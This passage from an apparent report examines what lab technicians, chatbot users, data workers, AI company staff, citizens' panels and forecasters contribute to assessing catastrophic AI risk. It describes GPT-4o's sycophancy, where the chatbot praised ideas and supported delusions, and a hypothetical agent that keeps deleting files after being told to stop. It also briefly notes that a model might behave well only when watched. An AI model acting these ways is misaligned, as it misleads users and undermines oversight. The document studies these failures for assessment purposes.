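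Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, some to a team, so that it disappears when the team splits up, and some to the way an organisation arranges its work. Such knowledge is hard to collect because skilled people may not know which of their habits are essential to an experiment. A technician who doesn't realise that she handles a flask in a special way won't mention it in an interview. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants researchers to watch scientists using AI tools in real experiments. Vogel warns in *AI and bio-threat assessments* that the AI systems governments use to assess threats will miss whatever nobody recorded, because they work from recorded data.

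The Soviet factory eventually succeeded, so the case shows that missing skills can delay a weapon by years, not that they make one impossible. Critics think even this is too reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the difficult chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus, which undercuts one of Vogel's main examples. But their dialogues only show what a model can describe in words, and Vogel argued that such descriptions were not enough.

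People with long laboratory experience disagree about this too. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory work by scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. An assessor who trusts laboratory experience would still have to choose between them and the virologists in Vogel's example.

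### What 153 beginners managed to do

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 beginners around Boston for their study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no technical teaching.

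The researchers divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had the same five tasks, which stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid
- growing human cells
- assembling pieces of DNA
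- producing a virus of a type that doctors use in gene therapy
- measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA

Participants knew the goal of each task, but had to find out for themselves how to reach it and which materials to use.

The researchers had decided beforehand to judge the result by the three middle tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

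The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

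More than half of the beginners working without AI managed to grow cells, even though this was expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. This counts against the idea that the need for tacit knowledge is an equal barrier at every step.

Beginners did much worse at assembling DNA, but poor manual skill explains less of this than it first seemed to. In the AI group, 56 people had apparently asked for the right pieces of DNA and only 12 succeeded, which would mean that about 21% of those who knew what to do could do it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many had asked for several wrong pieces as well as the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the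 right method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

Those 29 may have been more capable than the others, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. But bad advice from the models explains some of the failures that people had blamed on clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and suggest that a new trial might find a larger effect.

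The result therefore applies to the models of mid-2025. One of the trial's organisers wrote for the research group METR (2026) that four new leading models appeared during the trial, and several more generations have followed. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, so the trial didn't test whether a university's purchasing system would stop a novice. The trial included only novices, but METR wants similar studies of experts, and *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more because experts will reach dangerous abilities first.

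Companies still use much simpler tests. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either Beam or a rival model. None of them entered a laboratory, so the trial did not measure tacit knowledge or access to materials, as Reflection acknowledged. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices meaningful help, but a trial this small can't show that. The company already knows that written plans leave out manual skill, but a technician could tell it which steps beginners get wrong, and how often.

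### Who was a subject, and who was a source?

The 153 novices were lay people, and their work improved the evidence about a catastrophic risk, but they contributed mainly as research subjects. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the study's design, in which the novices had no part. Like the results of a drug trial, the study's results therefore don't count as lay knowledge.

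When the researchers asked participants about their experience, both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any other single resource, which suggests that people pick up laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants using AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Direct experience seems to have corrected the first group's belief that AI was helpful.

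Being skilled at the work is also different from knowing how well beginners will do at it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked three groups to predict how many novices would complete the three main tasks. One group, the superforecasters, had a proven record of accurate predictions, usually in other subjects.

| | Without AI | With AI |
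|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences are noisy. Still, people who have done something for twenty years may well forget how hard it was at first. Someone who regularly teaches laboratory beginners would probably have been better to ask, because she sees new students fail and finds out within days why they did.

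Biosafety officers, who are responsible for keeping laboratories safe, have another kind of experience. They are lay people on AI, but they know how a laboratory's precautions work in practice. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, one officer describes learning much of the job informally over nearly thirty years. There are only a few thousand biosafety officers in the United States, and their education ranges from high school to a doctorate. Collins and Evans would call those without formal credentials experience-based experts.

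Automation might make some of this knowledge obsolete, but it hasn't yet. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with lab experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes graduate students who have to repair machines that run experiments around the clock. An assessor who assumes that a robotic laboratory needs no skilled staff could test that assumption by asking these students about recent breakdowns.

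### The chatbot that agreed with everyone

Chatbot users are a much larger group than laboratory technicians, and they have noticed at least one serious fault that a company's tests missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

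Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users to see whether they preferred it, and both results looked good. Some OpenAI staff who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, so nobody could measure what was bothering them. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers.

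OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they put to it. Some reported that it had supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old model back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

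The testers who sensed the problem first were experienced model designers, not lay people, and their knowledge resembled the virologists' feel for when their material was ready. Most of the users who complained had no expertise in AI research, but many had used ChatGPT for months and could compare its behavior with that of the week before.

Users probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. These ratings were misleading because they recorded only whether somebody liked an answer. Users' written accounts were more informative because they could explain that an answer was flattering and why that was dangerous.

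People with relevant skill gave a warning but had no measurement to support it, and OpenAI released the model anyway. This bears on catastrophic failures because a company could make the same decision about a model with a more dangerous fault. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release on the basis of such judgements even when the measurements look good.

Users were unusually well placed to catch this fault. It appeared in ordinary conversations, anyone could recognise it, and the company could reverse it within days. But someone who gets a model's help to build a weapon has no reason to complain, and a system that behaves well whenever people are watching gives them nothing to report. If a company has let people download a model, it can't take back the copies. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its own account. It relies on testing before release for the severe risks it knows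 about, and expects to learn about subtler problems from everyday use.

### What users and data workers can report

The main advantage of having many users is that they encounter rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of every 10,000. If 5,000 test users each have one conversation, there is a 61% chance that none sees the failure. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, about 50,000 people would see the failure every week.

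Some companies and governments also invite the public to look for faults in AI systems before or after release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers who find a fault don't need to understand its cause, as long as a specialist can reproduce it.

A small failure is evidence about a catastrophe only if the two have something relevant in common. A report that an AI agent kept deleting files after its user told it to stop is relevant, because stopping a runaway system may depend on the same command. A report that a chatbot was rude probably isn't. An assessor would learn more from reading the relevant reports closely than from counting reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, relies largely on news stories, so its total can rise because journalists have become more interested or because more people use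 AI.

Data workers see a part of AI training that users don't. They write example answers for models to imitate, or judge which of two answers is better. They also know how often workers follow the companies' written instructions. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that between 33% and 46% of the online workers they had hired to summarise texts had used an AI model to do it. A developer training a safety system on what it believed were human judgements would want to know if many of them came from a chatbot.

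Data workers are not AI researchers, but they have practical experience producing the data that AI research uses. They may not share what they know, because someone paid by the task could lose work by admitting to a shortcut. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a data worker corrected an assessment of catastrophic risk, so their contribution is plausible but so far unproven.

### When AI company staff speak for themselves

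Employees of AI companies are the least lay of these groups, and many of them work on the official assessments. They matter here because they sometimes speak publicly outside those assessments. An employee may have witnessed a company rushing a test or ignoring a warning, which outsiders can't see.

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

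Senior executives signed the statement, and OpenAI responded with its own, which said that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories were therefore speaking outside the official assessments but mostly not against their employers. In an earlier, more confrontational letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

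Sceptics suspect that people who sign such statements want rules that would shut out competitors, or want to make their products sound powerful. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026) answers that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. They may well be sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken, as were the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to join these companies and to sign.

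The statement is therefore limited evidence about the risk. It shows that over a thousand people with inside knowledge want governments to be able to slow AI down. That is mainly a judgement about policy, though so many insiders probably wouldn't want this if they thought the danger was negligible. The statement doesn't give assessors any new facts about how a catastrophe might happen.

A single employee could provide a reason to have less confidence in a risk assessment. Suppose a tester says that her team needed three weeks to check a model for dangerous abilities and got three days. Anyone with access to the company's records could find out whether that was true, and if it was, the assessment would deserve less confidence, whatever its conclusion.

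## What have citizens' panels and public dialogues on AI contributed?

Technicians, chatbot users and AI company staff may know something about catastrophic risk from their work or the products they use. But most organisers of citizens' panels choose members who together resemble the population, so they rarely get anyone with an unusual job. If the United States has 5,000 biosafety officers among 265 million adults, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 2% chance of including one, and a panel of 40 has less than a 0.1% chance.

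A panel might still contribute everyday experience or notice something an assessment leaves out. Several panels have now discussed AI. Their results depended heavily on what the organisers asked, and few organisers asked about catastrophe.

### A thousand Americans rank their concerns

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a grant-funded nonprofit, tried to find out which AI risks the American public most wanted companies to measure and reduce. According to its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region took part online over two weeks. OpenAI agreed beforehand to meet some of the participants and respond to the results.

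The organisers asked participants what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". A website showed two possible answers at a time, and participants picked the one they preferred or added another. After moderation there were 136 answers, 92 written by staff and 44 by participants. Since people voted alone and heard no experts, the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to deliberation.

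Each statement got a score out of 100, based on how often it won. The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern (67). The second was that there should be enough regulation to make AI good for society (66). The next three were about controlling violence, hate speech and harmful answers (64), using AI to help people and not hurt them (64), and keeping it from being used for subversive purposes (63).

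Participants had written all five statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330, so the staff's list had probably missed something. But it may have missed a way of wording statements rather than a risk. The statement about controls combines several demands, and hardly anyone would vote against helping people. Judging by the wording, participants also wrote the two lowest-ranked statements, so their contributions may have been more extreme than the staff's.

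The statement ranked fourth from the bottom was about models repeating whatever the user will agree with, which is close to the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT in April 2025. The published wording seems to lack a "not", which may have lost it votes. The statement ranked just above it, with the same score of 37, was about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Most people in 2023 had little experience of either problem, and votes are a poor guide to how serious a problem will be when the voters haven't encountered it.

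Catastrophe was one of many subjects. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, including "Advanced AI", which covered systems that take over or develop survival instincts. Its ten statements came sixth on average, ahead of those on jobs and inequality. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse, which included weapons. The ranking shows how much people cared about each subject relative to the others, but nobody asked them how likely they thought any of these outcomes were.

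Six participants then joined a round table with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from the first few volunteers after short conversations, so they were not a random sample. One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which has left many people unable to find their way without it, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant learned at the meeting that he could not teach his chatbot, because chatbots don't generally learn from their conversations with users.

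These were the exercise's most useful facts. Researchers could test whether heavy users lose skills. A company that assumes its users know what a chatbot can do would want to hear from the man who had been trying to train one. Most of the exercise's other findings were about priorities.

OpenAI replied that it had already discussed overreliance in its safety document for GPT-4, and agreed that the problem needed more thorough tests and a clearer explanation. It also listed existing work, such as grants for experiments in public input, but did not promise a particular test or a date. Eighteen months after the report came out, OpenAI still had no specific test for sycophancy. Sycophancy is a different fault from overreliance, but it makes overreliance more dangerous.

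### What the moderators took out

The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant remarks. They also removed statements that the project could not act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the statement that the models shouldn't exist. The project was meant to collect ideas for tests that companies could run on their models, and that statement doesn't suggest any. It also doesn't answer the question, which was how to make AI safe. But the same is true of a statement that people should get rid of regulations and "just let it run wild", which the moderators kept and which came last. Participants therefore had no way to vote for having no AI, although they could vote against having no rules.

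This makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a fifth of the participants wanted AI development to stop. With no such statement to choose, they would probably have picked the stricter of the two options each time and looked like supporters of better oversight. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, but some of them may have wanted development to stop altogether.

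There were probably too few of them to change the ranking much. A statement that AI models should be "regulated like nuclear weapons" stayed in and scored 35, the third-lowest score, so a ban might have done just as badly. But this kind of ranking can't measure how strongly people feel. If a fifth of people think a ban matters more than everything else and the rest dislike the idea, a ban loses most of its contests and seems to have no support.

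The exclusion matters more for a risk assessment than for a ranking. The last step of an assessment is to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the answer may be no. If organisers accept only statements that a developer can act on by testing its product, the public can suggest ways to make the product safer but can't say that nobody should build it. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could have recommended against genetic engineering in the city, which gave its approval more weight.

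Beliefs about what people can act on also change. In 2023 a moderator might have thought that nobody could slow AI development. By July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss university EPFL held a much more thorough exercise with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually full account. The centre and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for the assembly, and Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed it. The organisers wanted to know, broadly, what people hoped for and feared from AI, and what they thought politicians and society should do.

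The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and free to come for four days, or about one in 40 of those invited. These volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as any difference in worry about AI between the volunteers and the people who didn't reply.

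In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. More were this concerned about hacking and other malicious uses (81%), fake content (77%) and privacy (65%), and fewer about job losses (59%). Respondents also chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of the choices and protecting workers 9.1%. The average respondent made nearly two choices, so about 40% of respondents picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and about 17% picked protecting workers.

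The assembly's proposals reversed that order. Work was one of the five issues its members chose, along with the role of the state, access and education, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible practices. They made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable.

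The members came closest in the preamble, which grew out of remarks they made at the end. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They also proposed an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. Such a body could also be given the job of checking whether people can still control a system, but the members did not propose this.

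The survey listed loss of control as a worry for people to tick, whereas assembly members had to think of it themselves, so we can't conclude that they considered it and decided it wasn't important. Marcel Salathé, an expert from EPFL, introduced the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament discussed regulation, data security and national independence in technology. These were sensible subjects for a Swiss assembly, but these talks alone would have given assembly members little help in turning a vague fear of uncontrollable AI into a proposal. They may also have thought that Switzerland could do more about copyright than about a system built in California.

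By the end, members on average viewed AI more favourably than when they arrived. They also rated the organisers as very neutral, giving EPFL 9.8 out of 11. This is good evidence that nobody pushed them openly, but members can't easily tell what a briefing has left out. One of their proposals was steady funding for AI research, with EPFL named as an example recipient. The idea may well have been their own, since universities were the institutions that survey respondents trusted most, but a host with nothing to gain would still have been better.

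Nearly all the proposals are judgements about what matters and who should be responsible. The members said that AI may be developing too fast for politics, which is a fair criticism of how governments plan, though experts often make it too. The members do not seem to have contributed any facts that an assessor of catastrophic risk could use.

### A county asks how it should use AI

In the United States, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in May and June 2026 on a much narrower subject. It grew out of the work of reporters who had used public records to obtain thousands of pages of chat logs showing how city officials used ChatGPT (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). These outsiders found facts that those in charge did not have. Jared Mead, a county councillor, told Sanford that most elected officials, including himself, had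 almost no idea how government was using AI.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says the assembly was asked how the county should use AI to make its services more effective and efficient. That wording assumes that the county should use it. One member, Hillary Moralez, said she had come hoping to stop everything and had since understood that this was "completely not an option". The question seems to have excluded that option from the start, whereas moderators of the American poll removed it after someone wrote it down.

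The organisers mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 by hand, partly to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They chose a group that resembled the county from those who replied, paid each member $500 and provided childcare. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the number of members as 40, but reporters counted 29, perhaps because some dropped out. The members met for about 40 hours over three weekends.

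KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the speakers at the county's assembly included university professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Members complained that they could not question the people they were writing rules for. They learned from a list that emergency call operators were using an AI tool, but no operator was there to tell them how often it made mistakes.

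Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to the assembly, was struck by the members' questions. They asked whether a system that was accurate on average could still be wrong about a particular person, and what would happen to their data if somebody bought the company that held it. He said that people who buy technology for governments don't usually ask him such things. This is one speaker's impression, published by Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for assemblies like this one. But the questions could expose real gaps, and anyone can check, for example, whether a contract covers the sale of the supplier.

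The members voted on more than 50 recommendations and passed the 35 that got at least 80% support. They asked the county to tell people when they are dealing with AI, to leave all final decisions to humans, and to set up an oversight board that would classify each system by its risk. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

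A high voting threshold makes sense for rules that everyone will have to live with, but it is a poor way to collect knowledge. If one member reported that the emergency tool failed whenever two people spoke at once, the number of votes for that claim would not affect whether it was true.

KNKX reports that when members raised the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators also steered them back to the assembly's question. Several members wrote a list of environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually added it to the final report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation Civic Genius ran the assembly, explained that the assembly had to concentrate on what the county directly controls.

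But the county does control where companies may build data centres. On 24 June, Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* declared an emergency and suspended new applications for data centres for six months in the parts of the county outside its cities. The assembly members who wanted to talk about data centres had picked a subject on which the council was about to act. The ordinance doesn't mention the assembly, and the council passed it two weeks before receiving the assembly's report, so there is no reason to think the assembly caused it.

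### A group that discussed extinction

The AI Risk Inquiry asked its members about human extinction, but it recruited them in a way that makes their answers hard to use. Project Save the World, run by the Canadian peace researcher Metta Spencer, advertised the inquiry in Peace Magazine's *Preparing for AI's Dangers?* (2025), which told readers that if they weren't worried about AI, they had not been paying attention. Fifteen people registered and paid to take part. They read articles and watched expert talks at home, and met once a week for five weeks from late October 2025.

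Eight of them joined the final session, which Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) transcribes. The magazine acknowledges that the organisers could not choose members by lot. It calls the group diverse, and the members did differ in nationality, but people who pay to attend a course on the dangers of AI are likely to believe that AI is dangerous. Their agreement that it seriously threatens humanity is therefore very weak evidence of what the public thinks or of how dangerous AI is.

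Spencer led the session by reading out questions. Before asking how worried members were about AI escaping human control, she told them that leading scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were very alarmed. Most of those who answered shared the concern.

Individual members' comments are more informative than the consensus. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, said that even a 2% or 5% risk would be unacceptable, which is a value judgement. Leon Kosals, a professor, objected that nobody could define the threat clearly enough to evaluate it, which is a criticism of giving any percentage at all. Brian von Herzen, who founded a climate organisation, argued that an unrestricted AI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. This factual claim matters a great deal for any treaty, but specialists were already debating it.

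Nitin Sonawane, an Indian engineer who has walked through 51 countries, doubted that retraining could reach everyone in India and Africa who lost work to AI. Of all the group's remarks, this was the most clearly connected to a member's own life. Nobody in the group had comparable experience of anything like an escaped AI system, and on that subject they relied on the experts they had read.

Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists nine recommendations. The one on keeping AI under control mostly repeats proposals by Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The members also reported disagreeing about whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some thought this would spread power more widely, while others accepted Hinton's argument that it would help people misuse AI,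 for instance to create dangerous viruses.

The members wrote that pausing AI development until designers could make it safe would be ideal but unrealistic. Spencer had left a pause off her list of questions because she thought many of its supporters had given up hope, but then raised it anyway. The members' view that a pause was impractical was a prediction about politics, which they also had no special knowledge of, and it may have led them to recommend less than they wanted.

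### Three more panels, and what changed

In November 2023, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought eleven people chosen by lot to London for the People's Panel on AI. They attended public events around the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the risks of the most advanced models, including catastrophe. The panel had no part in the summit itself, and its subject was broader. Its recommendations included an international body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and training for people whose work would change.

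Belgium held a larger panel in early 2024, while it was chairing meetings of EU ministers. Sixty people chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing how the EU should approach AI. Negotiators had already agreed the main content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to affect the most important European decision on the subject.

In deliberative polling, researchers at Stanford University survey a sample of people, give them balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In October 2023 they worked with Meta to poll more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave, including when they give advice and how human they should seem. A later poll, with several technology companies, was about AI agents. The method is good at measuring how people's opinions change,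 but since the researchers write the questions, participants have less room to introduce a risk that nobody else has thought of.

| Process | Members | How they joined | Did organisers ask about catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 | Sample matched to the population | As one of 15 categories |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | By lot | Not as the main question |
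| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | Over 1,500 | Samples from four countries | No |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | By lot | Not as the main question |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | By lot from volunteers | In the survey, not in the assembly's brief |
| AI Risk Inquiry, 2025–26 | 15 | Paid to register | Yes |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40 | By lot from volunteers | No |

None of these groups is known to have changed an assessment of catastrophic risk. The closest case is OpenAI's statement that overreliance needed better tests, but OpenAI had recognised the problem before the public ranked it. A company may adopt a panel's idea without crediting it, so a panel could have an effect that outsiders cannot trace.

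The Snohomish assembly has the best chance of changing an ordinary decision, because the county council agreed in advance to respond. The council formally recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Mead expected the council to adopt some recommendations but probably not all. Councillors and assembly members met in November to discuss the lessons. The announcement of that meeting, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, described the recommendations but did not mention any that had become policy.

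The lack of effect on risk assessments isn't surprising, since the organisers do not seem to have given any of these groups a risk assessment to examine. The Cambridge board could ask for documents, but members of the AI panels mostly heard talks about AI in general. Nobody showed them, for example, a company's reasons for believing that its model could not help a novice make a weapon, so they had no chance to notice a wrong assumption.

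## How well do laypeople estimate the probability of AI outcomes?

Organisers of citizens' panels on AI have rarely asked members how likely a catastrophe is. Survey researchers have asked the public, often putting the same questions to AI experts and to people with a record of accurate forecasting. Their results bear on the boldest claim supporters of public participation make, that lay people judge risks as well as experts do. If that were true of AI, assessors could use the public's probability estimates directly, even if lay people contributed no new facts.

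### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain may have been right about the odds even if the day stayed dry. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

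Suppose a woman gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new AI model by June, and a 30% chance that a court will order the company to withdraw it by December. The company releases the model and no court intervenes. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and her score is the average of the squares, 0.065. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25 whatever happened. If she had given a 95% chance that a court would intervene, that one confident mistake would have raised her score to 0.47, which is worse than answering 50% to both.

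Exaggerating doesn't help either. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but says *p*, she should expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. She can't do anything about the second part, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Events with a probability near 50% therefore produce worse scores than near-certainties, and it is fair to compare two people's scores only if they answered the same questions.

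### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. They first gave their probabilities in private and then spent months arguing about them online.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' final figure was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was not sure whether argument or the news had changed the experts' estimates.

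By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

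| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the last row had been a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

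The experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists expect fast progress in their own field and this happened to be right about AI. The climate questions give some support to the second explanation. Both groups overestimated progress in new climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

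Neither group beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute also gave questions to a sample of educated members of the public. Their scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median, so a typical member of this group would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Some of this gap may come from the same unlikely events, because a person who gives a 15% chance to things that almost never happen will steadily lose points, even if she understands the subjects fairly well.

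Superforecasters are laypeople on most of the subjects they forecast, so their record shows that someone can forecast well without being a specialist. But it is very weak evidence of how well most people forecast, because superforecasters are selected for accuracy and work harder at the task. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, and the others did very well on a public forecasting website. In the paper's own surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each questionnaire, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for members of the public.

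### The public on ordinary questions

The public looks better on ForecastBench, a continuing test that the institute set up to compare AI models with people. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A computer generates the others from databases, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher in a month. The first results, in *ForecastBench* (2025), cover 498 questions:

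| Brier score | Public median | Superforecaster median |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 0.153 | 0.118 |
| Market questions | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| All questions | 0.121 | 0.096 |

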